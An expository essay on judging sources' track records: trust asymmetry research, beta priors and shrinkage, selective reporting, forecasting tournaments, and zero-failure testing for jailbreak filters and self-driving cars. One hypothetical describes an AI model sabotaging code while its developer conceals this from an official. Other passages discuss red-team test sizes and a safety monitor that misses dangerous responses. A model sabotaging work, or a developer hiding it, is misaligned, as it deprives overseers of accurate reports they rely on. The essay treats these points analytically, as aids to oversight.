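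Slovic attributed the asymmetry to a negativity bias, a general tendency to notice bad information more and give it more weight. But his list of items would produce an asymmetry even among people without that bias. The most damaging items included falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, all serious acts of dishonesty. Many of the good items, such as keeping good records, were things that a badly run plant would do too. If 95 per cent of well-run plants and 70 per cent of badly run ones keep good records, hearing that a plant does should multiply the odds that it is well run by about 1.4, while hearing that it doesn't should divide those odds by 6. The good item with the most effect was a local board with the power to close the plant, which managers with something to hide would have resisted.

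In a second nuclear study, Eiser and White compared news of single events with news of lasting policies. A good policy raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, about as much as a bad policy lowered it (1.68). A good event raised trust by only 0.83 points, while a bad event lowered it by 1.55. A policy covers many occasions, so it is reasonable to learn more from a good policy than from a single good event.

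### Prior attitudes

Nuclear power was unpopular, so Slovic's participants may have given bad news more weight because it agreed with what they already thought. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues examined this in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), using two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. People who distrusted an industry at the start had less trust in it after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, they also found the bad news more informative than the good news, and more informative than trusting people did.

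*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news kept its extra weight only among people in the middle, who had no strong opinion to defend.

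Eiser and White also describe an experiment that varied only the industry. Participants read about six good and six bad events, set either in nuclear power or in the pharmaceutical industry, which they viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news did for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. A negativity bias acting alone would have given bad news the larger effect in both industries.

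### Misses, false alarms and cover-ups

Some failures raise trust. Eiser and White described eight events at a nuclear plant to participants. In each, the managers judged either that there was a danger or that there wasn't, were right or wrong, and told the public or kept quiet. In one event, they shut the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty warning system. Admitting this false alarm raised trust even more than openly reporting a real danger did. Trust fell heavily only when managers concealed a miss. It fell much less when they admitted that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a tank and that a toxic leak had followed.

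Whether the managers had been right made no significant difference overall. In the published version, *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) call this a "False Alarm Effect" and explain it by cue diagnosticity, or how informative each cue is. A false alarm is a failure of detection, but it is also evidence about motives, because managers who put output first seldom stop a plant when there is no danger. The public warning is also evidence of honesty. Participants seem to have cared more about motives and honesty than about the detection failure.

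That can be a sound inference about one event. Eiser and White tested only single events, and they note that people may respond differently to a manager who repeatedly raises false alarms. The inference also fails when false alarms don't harm the source. If a warning about an AI model's dangerous abilities also advertises the model's power, even a careless company has a motive to issue one, so the warning is poor evidence of care.

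### Bias or correct inference

Prior trust sets the starting odds but shouldn't change the weight of a piece of news, as long as everyone agrees on p and q. If good news multiplies the odds that a plant is well run by 4 and bad news divides them by 4, a person who is 80 per cent sure the plant is well run goes up to 94 per cent after good news and down to 50 after bad. Bad news therefore has the larger effect in percentage points. For someone who starts at 20 per cent, good news has the larger effect, because it raises the figure to 50 while bad news lowers it to 6. The surveys found the opposite, with distrustful people more impressed by bad news.

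People who distrust an industry may discount good news about it out of bias, or because the news often comes from the industry itself, which gives them grounds to doubt it. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a body that all participants trust confirm every event. If distrustful people still discounted the good news, doubts about who reported it could not be the reason.

To test for a negativity bias, a researcher could ask each participant how many of 100 well-run plants and how many of 100 badly run ones would keep poor records. Someone who answers 5 and 30 should divide the odds that a plant is well run by six on learning that its records are poor. Dividing them by ten, with no similar excess for good news, would show a negativity bias. The researcher would have to ask for a probability and avoid the word "trust", because a person may think a plant is probably safe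 and still decline to trust it when a mistake would do so much harm. A good part of Slovic's asymmetry is probably correct inference from the items he chose, and the reversal for pharmaceuticals suggests that attitudes account for much of the rest. How much negativity bias remains is unknown, because none of the nuclear and food surveys made this comparison.

### Trust between AI agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by what AI agents would pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents play a series of games. To escape each game, they need a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. An agent can spend a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or it can rely on that agent's answer. An agent that offers a wrong password dies, but if nobody offers a password, the game removes an agent at random. Three of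 the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen could choose when it would be wrong.

Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the ten faultless games that followed a single failure in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong once, at the start |
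|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a partner that was always right, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent within a few games. After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as often as if it had no history with the partner, while Opus and GPT-5.1 checked at rates in between. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms, and that most models' checking did not return to its lowest level within eleven games. Sonnet is an exception, as the early failure had no visible effect on its average. The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the faultless partner.

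Slow recovery in this game may be reasonable. The puzzles use one- and two-digit numbers, which a reliable partner should almost never get wrong, so a single error is strong evidence that the partner is unreliable, while a correct answer is weak evidence that it is reliable. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) describes another reason bad impressions can last among people. People avoid those who made a bad impression, and so miss later behaviour that might have corrected it. Avoidance can't explain Chen's result, because the agents had to keep playing with the same partner and the suspicious ones examined its work more. But it could easily affect an official who stops reading a company's safety reports after a bad one.

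Chen's best evidence against simple counting comes from the timing of failures. When the partner failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner. When the partner failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24 per cent, about the same as after one failure. Someone who counted failures would treat the two records alike, and someone who gave recent events more weight would be more suspicious of the second. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, though, since three of the nine games behind the lower figure came before the second failure. The agents also had to infer that the partner was wrong from conflicting answers or a teammate's death, and two failures in a row make the culprit easier to identify. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules.

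### One failed claim, read two ways

Suppose the official starts out 90 per cent sure that the developer that announced it had found no sabotage is honest. Of every 100 models that do sabotage code, the developer's tests would miss the behaviour in 30, whether or not the developer is honest. An honest developer would also conceal the sabotage in 1 more, perhaps because a manager panicked, and a dishonest developer would conceal it in 20 more. An honest developer would therefore wrongly announce 31 of the 100 models as clean, and a dishonest one 50.

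When outsiders catch the model sabotaging code and nobody yet knows why the developer didn't report it, the failure counts 1.6 to 1 against honesty, and the official's estimate that the developer is honest falls from 90 to 85 per cent. If the test logs then show that staff saw the sabotage and left it out, the evidence counts 20 to 1 against honesty and the estimate falls to 31 per cent. If the logs show that the tests missed it, the estimate returns to 90 per cent and the failure counts against the developer's skill instead. If skilled developers miss such behaviour 20 per cent of the time and less skilled ones 40 per cent, an official who had thought the developer as likely as not to be skilled should now put the chance that it is skilled at one in three.

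Whether the official reads a failure as an honest miss or a deception also determines which of the developer's other claims to doubt. After an honest miss, the official should put less faith in the developer's other reports that a test found nothing, but can still believe its account of which tests it ran and what they showed. After a deception, the official should doubt every claim that rests on the developer's word, including past successes for which the developer supplied the evidence.

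The developer's technical skill is separate from its honesty, but people tend to confuse the two. *'If Immoral Then Unable'* reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, in which people inferred low ability from immoral acts more readily than immorality from incompetent ones. Inferring low ability would be backwards here, because the developer could conceal the sabotage only if its tests had worked.

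## How to weigh short and uneven track records

The calculations so far used two kinds of source, reliable and unreliable, with known values of p and q. Real sources have success rates anywhere between poor and excellent, and an official has to estimate a new source's rate from a handful of claims. Suppose one developer has made two claims about its safeguards, both right, and another has made 20, of which 17 were right. The first developer's success rate is 100 per cent and the second's is 85 per cent, but two claims are far too few to show that the first is more reliable.

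### Adding a record to a group average

The usual method starts from a comparison group, such as all developers who make claims about safeguards, and its average success rate. Suppose the average is 80 per cent. The official writes it as if it were a small record, here 8 successes and 2 failures, and adds the developer's own results:

estimated success rate = (8 + successes) ÷ (10 + claims)

Adding the imaginary record of eight right out of ten gives the developer with two out of two 10/12 and the one with 17 out of 20 25/30, both 83 per cent. Statisticians call the imaginary record a beta prior because it stands for a beta distribution, a curve showing how common each success rate is in the group. If the claims are independent, Bayes' rule requires adding the results like this. Doing so moves each developer's rate towards the group average, an effect called shrinkage, and it affects short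 records most. Actual results make up a sixth of the first estimate and two-thirds of the second.

The two estimates are equal, but the first is less certain. There is a 95 per cent chance that the first developer's true rate lies between 59 and 98 per cent, and the same chance that the second's lies between 68 and 94 per cent. One more failure would lower the first estimate to 77 per cent, but the second only to 81 per cent.

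For a developer with no record, the estimate starts at the group's average success rate, 80 per cent. One success raises it by 1.8 percentage points and one failure lowers it by 7.3, about four times as much. That ratio matches the odds of success in the group, 80 to 20, so the expected change is again zero. In a group that averages 20 per cent, a success would move the estimate four times as much as a failure.

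People who test language models often use a simpler method, putting error bars around the observed success rate with the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method is unreliable on small records. For two successes out of two, it gives error bars of zero width, as if the developer could never fail. For 17 out of 20, it gives a range of 69 to 101 per cent. Even with 100 cases, its 95 per cent ranges contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time in simulations. The beta method did better, though the simulations favoured it by drawing success rates from the same prior it assumed.

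### Choosing the comparison group

The estimate for a short record depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior successes and failures | What the group is like | Estimate for 2 out of 2 | Estimate for 17 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | Averages 80%, members differ moderately | 83% | 83% |
| 80 and 20 | Averages 80%, members much alike | 80% | 81% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Averages 80%, most members very good or very bad | 93% | 85% |
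| 1 and 1 | Every success rate equally common | 75% | 82% |
| 2 and 8 | Averages 20%, members differ moderately | 33% | 63% |

The prior of 1 and 1, which Bowyer and colleagues use, is less neutral than it looks. It implies that sources who are right 5 per cent of the time are as common as sources who are right 95 per cent of the time, which is implausible for most groups.

The size of the prior should reflect how much members of the group really differ, which the official can estimate from their records. If every member had a true rate of 80 per cent, luck alone would give ten-claim records a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is about 17 points, the extra spread comes from real differences between members, and a prior worth ten claims matches that spread.

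Choosing the group is harder. A company's claim about its jailbreak filter can be grouped with all safety claims by AI companies, with all claims about jailbreak filters, or with the company's own earlier claims. The narrower groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer results, so their averages are less certain. Someone who picks the group after seeing the record can pick one that gives the answer they want. Moving from a group that averages 80 per cent to one that averages 20 changes the estimate for the two-claim developer by 50 points. The change is 20 points for a record of 17 out of 20, and only 3 for 170 out of 200. With a short record, the official should therefore try several defensible groups. If they all lead to the same decision, the official doesn't need to choose between them.

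### Unequal difficulty

A source can also raise its success rate by answering easy questions. Suppose one researcher gets nine out of ten right on questions where other sources average 95 per cent, and another gets five out of ten right where others average 30 per cent. The first has the higher success rate but scored slightly below the others' average of 9.5 out of ten, while the second scored two above the others' average of three.

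The same problem affects the Brier score, the usual measure for sources that state probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate can expect a score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A source that sticks to rare disasters will therefore score well without skill. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of event, a forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1. The second score is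 better, even though an official whose job is to prevent rare disasters would want the first forecaster.

Comparing sources on the same questions keeps differences in difficulty from skewing the result, but often too few sources have answered the same ones. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studies the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics. Participants chose their own questions and left about two-thirds of the possible forecasts blank. In the paper's extreme example, one financial analyst covers car makers and another covers telecoms, so they share no questions, and one industry may be easier to predict.

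Bo and colleagues use an item response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its common form:

log-odds of a right answer = a × (skill − difficulty)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A source whose skill equals the question's difficulty is right half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply a question separates strong sources from weak ones. A source whose skill is one unit above the difficulty will be right 73 per cent of the time when a is 1 and 95 per cent when a is 3. Two sources that answered different sets of questions, with none in common, can still be compared if other sources answered some questions from each set.

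The gain from adjusting for question difficulty depends on how much the questions overlap. Bo and colleagues used three years of forecasts to predict how 130 forecasters would score in the fourth. Their model's estimates explained 39 per cent of the variation, against 37 per cent for plain Brier scores. The small difference isn't surprising, because these very active forecasters had answered nearly all the same questions. Adjustment matters more on ForecastBench, a running test of AI and human forecasters, because newer AI systems answer different questions from older ones. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that in the organisers' simulations the adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

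Adjustment works less well as the chain of comparisons gets longer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with ForecastBench's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, so the ranking of one against the other depended entirely on models that came in between. Surprising events are also a problem, because an event that surprises nearly everyone does little to show who is skilled. Bo and colleagues' model fitted poorly on 13 of 32 questions where the status quo changed, but on only 7 of 120 where it held.

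People who make safety claims have rarely answered the same questions, but an official can ask a developer, its critics and an outside evaluator to predict the same test result before anyone runs the test. Each could also rate how hard the prediction is. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) uses forensic examiners' own difficulty ratings as evidence about each item, in addition to whether they got it right.

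### Claims that succeed or fail together

How much ten claims that rest on a single evaluation should count for depends on r, the correlation between their results beyond what the source's general skill explains:

effective number of claims = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between n claims is 0, they are independent and count as n claims, but if r is 1, they are all right or all wrong together and count as one. Ten claims with r at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent claims. Adding more claims of the same kind hardly helps. Even a thousand claims with r at 0.5 count for less than two independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

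To estimate r, the official can ask how much one failure would raise the chance of another. Suppose each of a source's claims is known to have a 20 per cent chance of failing. If learning that one claim had failed would raise the chance for the next to 60 per cent, r is 0.5. The official then uses the effective number in the beta calculation. With the prior of 8 and 2, nine correct claims out of ten give an estimate of 85 per cent if the claims are independent. If r is 0.5, the same results count as about 1.64 successes and 0.18 failures, and the estimate is 82 per cent.

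Small correlations also matter when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to tests in which people attack a model with harmful prompts. Test designers usually write many variations on a few templates, and a model that resists one variation tends to resist the others. The number of prompts per template therefore replaces n in the formula's denominator. With 25 variations on each template and r at only 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts provides about as much evidence as 290 independent prompts. The paper calls this use of the formula a first-order heuristic because it corrects the spread of the results without describing their full distribution.

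Correlations of 0.1 are not unusual. Most correlations within groups of students lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found, using two popular tests of language models, that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error loses as much precision as discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

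A gambler can also look like an expert when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about 2025, many of which depend on who wins the American presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for both results, but a gambler who assumes that one candidate will win and answers accordingly has about an even chance of an excellent score. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a different starting date for each set of forecasts, so that no single event decides every result. Similarly, a researcher may have made ten correct predictions about AI that all followed from a belief that models would keep improving quickly. Because those predictions amount to one large bet, an official should look for correct predictions that people with the opposite belief could also have made.

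### Missing and selected results

Everything so far assumes that the official sees the whole record, but often the source or a critic has chosen which parts to show. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reliable sources are right 90 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 60 per cent, and that a company that has made 20 claims advertises five successes. Five successes in a row would normally multiply the odds that the company is reliable by 7.6. But almost any company with 20 claims, reliable or not, has five successes to advertise, so the advertisement should not change the odds.

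A critic's list of failures has the same weakness if the critic chose which ones to include. Five failures would normally divide the odds that a source is reliable by about 1,000. Yet even a reliable source that made 100 claims would have at least five failures 98 per cent of the time, so five failures picked from 100 claims are almost worthless as evidence. Critics can do this most easily to prolific sources, which have more failures to pick from. But if the critic searched all 100 claims and found only five failures, the list is excellent evidence that the source is reliable, since an unreliable one would have had about 40.

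The remedy in both cases is to find out how many claims there were and how someone chose which ones to show. If there are too many to score, the official can score a random sample or set a rule in advance, such as scoring every safety claim in a company's system cards for a given year.

When results are missing, the official can at least calculate how much they could matter. Suppose a source has nine published successes, one published failure and ten claims with unpublished results. With the prior of 8 and 2, the estimate is 85 per cent if the missing results resemble the published ones, 90 per cent if they were all successes and 57 per cent if they were all failures. If the official knows that the source always publishes its successes, the ten missing results must all be failures, and 57 per cent is the right estimate.

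Some gaps in a track record do less damage than others. When Bo and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of the forecasts from a simulated tournament, the correlation between estimated and true skill fell only from 0.97 to 0.88, or to 0.85 when the gaps depended on the forecasters' skill. The deleted forecasts stood for questions that people chose not to answer. The gaps are much worse when a company looks at its test results before deciding whether to publish them, and adjusting for difficulty can't correct for that.

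Deadlines can bias a record even when nobody hides anything. If a pessimist predicted in 2024 that ten different disasters would happen by 2030, and two have happened by the end of 2026, their scored record is two out of two, because none of the other eight predictions can fail until 2030. The bias runs the other way for someone who predicted that ten safeguards would hold until 2030, because only failures can be scored early. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in collections of questions used to test AI forecasters. In one collection, anyone who knew that the results were already in could trivially answer at least 10 per cent of the questions. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date, which would work equally well for safety claims.

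### Why the winner may not be the best

Many sources come to an official's attention because they got something spectacularly right. A reader's comment on the Slate Star Codex essay *The General Factor Of Correctness* describes a scam that exploits this. The swindler tells 500 people that a stock will rise and another 500 that it will fall, then drops the half who got the wrong prediction and repeats the process with the rest. After eight rounds, about four people have seen eight correct predictions in a row and are ready to pay for the ninth.

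The same thing happens without a swindler when enough people make predictions. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right. Shrinkage corrects for this if the prior comes from the whole field. An official who takes the prior from other famous forecasters will overrate whoever has the perfect record. Where nearly everyone is guessing, a suitable prior might be 50 successes and 50 failures, and eight right out of eight then raises the estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent.

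Dominus looked for forecasters on ForecastBench who could beat the prediction-market price they had been shown. Of 527 entries, 437 clearly did worse than the price. If none of the other 90 had any real advantage, about two would still have seemed to beat it by luck. The two that did were an AI system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast. Dominus gives both more credit than a lucky pair would deserve, because others had singled them out beforehand. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who had a reputation from earlier tournaments, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention by doing well on the same leaderboard.

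The winner of a large tournament may not be one of its best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5 to 95 per cent. The best contestant always stated the true probability. The others' forecasts were randomly too high or too low, by an amount that rose steadily from almost nothing for the second best to 30 percentage points for the worst. The contestant with the lowest total of squared errors won. The winner was most often around the 100th best contestant, and the best never won. Yet in a contest between two forecasters, one who always knew the true probability would win 87 per cent of the time against one who was 10 points off.

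The explanation is easiest to see if every event has a true probability of 50 per cent. A perfect forecaster says 50 per cent each time and always scores exactly 25. Someone who says 30 or 70 per cent at random averages a worse score of 29, but with a standard deviation of about 2. Among a hundred or more such people, one or two may score around 23 by luck. The handful of nearly perfect forecasters can't match that, because they all make nearly the same predictions and score close to 25.

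This extreme result requires some contestants to be almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors of 15 to 45 points, better forecasters became more likely to win, although the winner still often came from outside the top few. We should expect this milder result for AI safety, where forecasts are unlikely to be almost perfect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts don't scatter as widely around the truth.

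A winner's margin helps show how much luck was involved. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation due to luck of at most δ/√N. For forecasters who differ by 10 points over 100 questions, that limit is 0.01, so a lead should exceed 0.02 before anyone concludes that the leader is better. MacKay once won a World Cup prediction tournament by 0.002 and thinks the win was probably luck. Ten questions are too few to tell a very good forecaster from a perfect one, because the required lead rises to about 0.06, while being 10 points off on every question worsens a forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

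Doing well repeatedly is much better evidence of skill than doing well once. The Good Judgment Project picked the top 2 per cent of its forecasters each year and put them in elite teams of superforecasters. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Aldous quotes the project's researchers as reporting that this didn't happen in either of two consecutive years, over hundreds of questions. Some of the superforecasters' continued success may have come from working in elite teams rather than from skill they had when they were picked.

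### Whether accuracy carries over

An official may have to judge a source with an excellent record in another field, such as a superforecaster who has started forecasting AI. *The General Factor Of Correctness* asks whether a single quality makes people right about unrelated disputes, much as general intelligence is supposed to help with many kinds of test. Its example is the once unpopular theory that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, which later evidence supported. If such a quality exists, economists who accepted the theory early deserve a little extra trust on economics.

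The essay's best evidence in favour is the superforecasters. Many had no special knowledge of international affairs, and one was a pharmacist, yet they reportedly did better than professional intelligence analysts. The essay treats brilliant people with foolish beliefs, such as Newton, who studied alchemy, as exceptions to a general pattern. In the same way, mathematical and verbal ability go together on average, even though some mathematicians are bad at languages. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) relies on a similar idea and uses short tests of general thinking to find people who will forecast well. But its model assumes that one kind of ability underlies all the tests, so it can't show that there is only one.

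The essay also raises several reasons for doubt. Anyone can be right about most disputes by agreeing with the experts, so only disagreements with them should count. People who believe in Bigfoot and astrology may well be wrong about many other things, which would produce a correlation across fields without helping anyone choose between two sensible sources. If that is the main effect, wild errors in other fields are a good reason for distrust, but successes there are only a weak reason for trust. In the essay's own survey data, people whose stated probabilities better matched how often they were right were more likely to accept global warming, but the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

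AI forecasters provide some evidence too. ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, generated from statistics such as share prices and counts of riots, and "market" questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, on a 100-point scale, while scores on dataset questions were much closer. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had an interest in the comparison. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* shows a similar divide three months later, with 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions and only two on market questions.

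Skill at one kind of question didn't fully carry over to the other, even within a single benchmark. The gap shrank quickly, though, which suggests the two skills overlap. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on such benchmarks shows a general ability to forecast. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts.

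Studies that compare accuracy with beliefs about AI are harder to interpret. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) scored experts on two forecasting questions and compared their scores with their views on digital minds, meaning computer systems that could have experiences. The more accurate experts tended to expect the welfare capacity of digital minds to grow faster, but none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Two questions are such a poor measure of accuracy that the study could easily have missed a real connection. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate people believe about digital minds, since nobody can yet check who is right.

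An official can still give some weight to a record from another field. Suppose a forecaster has been right on 38 of 40 political questions. With the prior of 8 and 2, the estimate for politics is 92 per cent, 12 points above the group average. Suppose also that skill at political questions and skill at AI safety questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.3, which is only a guess. The official should then expect the forecaster to be 3.6 points above average on AI safety, or right about 84 per cent of the time. Two correct claims out of two about AI safety would give almost the same estimate.

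## What a long run without failures shows

Suppose a developer reports that its jailbreak filter stopped all 3,000 attacks in a test. A filter that lets through one attack in 10,000 would produce the same result about three times in four. A run without failures makes high failure rates implausible, and a longer run makes lower rates implausible too, but no run can show that a system never fails.

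### The rule of three

If each attack succeeds with probability u, independently of the others, the chance that none of n attacks succeeds is (1 − u)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials, finds the upper limit on u by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = −3.0. For small u, ln(1 − u) is almost exactly −u, so

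u ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the filter's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The approximation is rough for short runs, so the exact equation is better for them. At the same confidence level, a company whose first ten releases caused no incident could still have a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

"95 per cent confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the limit, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of a run this long without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on the prior, so it needn't be 95 per cent. The limit is also not a best guess at the rate. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial patient suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can suggest a higher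 frequency than the true one. For example, a trial of 300 patients can't bring the limit below 1 in 100, however harmless the drug is.

If one attack gets through, the developer needs a longer run to support the same claim. The equation now sets the chance of at most one failure to 5 per cent:

(1 − u)ⁿ + n × u × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,990 trials if there are no failures, 4,740 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two. The first failure therefore adds about 1,750 trials to the number needed, and the second adds about 1,550.

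Many tests of AI models are too short to check whether a model stays within a limit of one failure in 1,000 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through all of them without a harmful answer 59 per cent of the time. The paper also compares a clean run with a run that has one failure. When the possible failure rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with one failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. When the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a run with one failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

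The rule also applies only if nobody adjusted the system to fit the test. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) study software that estimates shoppers' ages. They run the test first and then set the age threshold just high enough that no under-18 gets through, which guarantees a clean result. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it is. With the threshold set this way, the software also wrongly stopped between 18 and 29 per cent of adults in their simulations.

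### Why the prior matters so much

The rule of three leaves out what the official knew before the test. Bayes' rule can include that knowledge, but the result depends heavily on it after a clean run, because the only failures in the beta estimate used earlier for short records are then the imaginary ones in the prior. With 3,000 clean trials, a prior of one failure and one success gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000, while a prior of 0.01 failures and 0.99 successes gives about 1 in 300,000. If 30 of the 3,000 trials had failed, both priors would give about 1 in 100.

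*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that people often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. Such a prior contains detailed assumptions that nobody has justified. These assumptions may do little harm when there are plenty of failures to outweigh them, but when there are few or none, they can determine the result.

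Software-reliability researchers introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011. An assessor using this method states only beliefs they can defend, such as being 90 per cent sure that a system's failure rate is below some goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a belief. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test results, and the assessor reports that confidence. That prior depends on both the claim and the results, so an assessor who reuses it for a different claim or different results may be too optimistic.

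### Testing self-driving cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality.

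Suppose instead that the manufacturer aimed for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and that an assessor is 90 per cent sure, from evidence gathered before the road test, that it succeeded. The least favourable prior puts that 90 per cent at the worst rate that still meets the goal and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. The 10 per cent goes there because a car much more dangerous than human drivers would probably have killed someone during the test, while a slightly more dangerous one could easily have finished it without a death.

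An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a car meets the safety goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Being 95 per cent sure takes odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car that meets the goal has a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, and one with the human fatality rate has a 47 per cent chance. Dividing 99 by 47 gives 2.1, so 69 million miles without a fatality are enough. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure needs to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a fatality.

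The method can require less testing than the rule of three, but only if the assessor has good evidence from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely, does not use machine learning, and can be verified by conventional methods. Such a backup would be hard to build for a language model. OpenAI's monitor for hacking content, for example, is an AI system and misses some dangerous responses.

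A fatality changes the figures a great deal. The right-hand column applies the paper's formula to the same claim after one fatality.

| Belief before the test | Miles needed with no fatality | Miles needed with one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Every fatality rate equally likely | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% sure the car meets the goal, least favourable prior | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 10% sure the car meets the goal, least favourable prior | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

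For the confident assessor, one fatality raises the required mileage about 22-fold. In the paper's own example, which uses a stricter limit, one fatality raises it to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if every rate is equally likely.

The increase is so large because the least favourable prior changes after a fatality. It now puts the 90 per cent at the lowest rate the assessor thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one fatality in a million billion miles to allow for events such as a burst tyre. A fatality would be extremely unlikely in so safe a car, so it counts about 11 million to 1 against the car. But that minimum is only a rough guess. Raising it to one in a trillion miles would cut the 1.56 billion to about 920 million but leave the figure for a clean run unchanged. The conservative result after a failure therefore deserves less trust than the one for a clean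 run, unless the assessor can defend the minimum.

### Failures in software tests

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) also find that each added failure sharply raises the amount of testing required. Failures in a row raise it more than isolated ones, because they suggest that one failure makes another likely.

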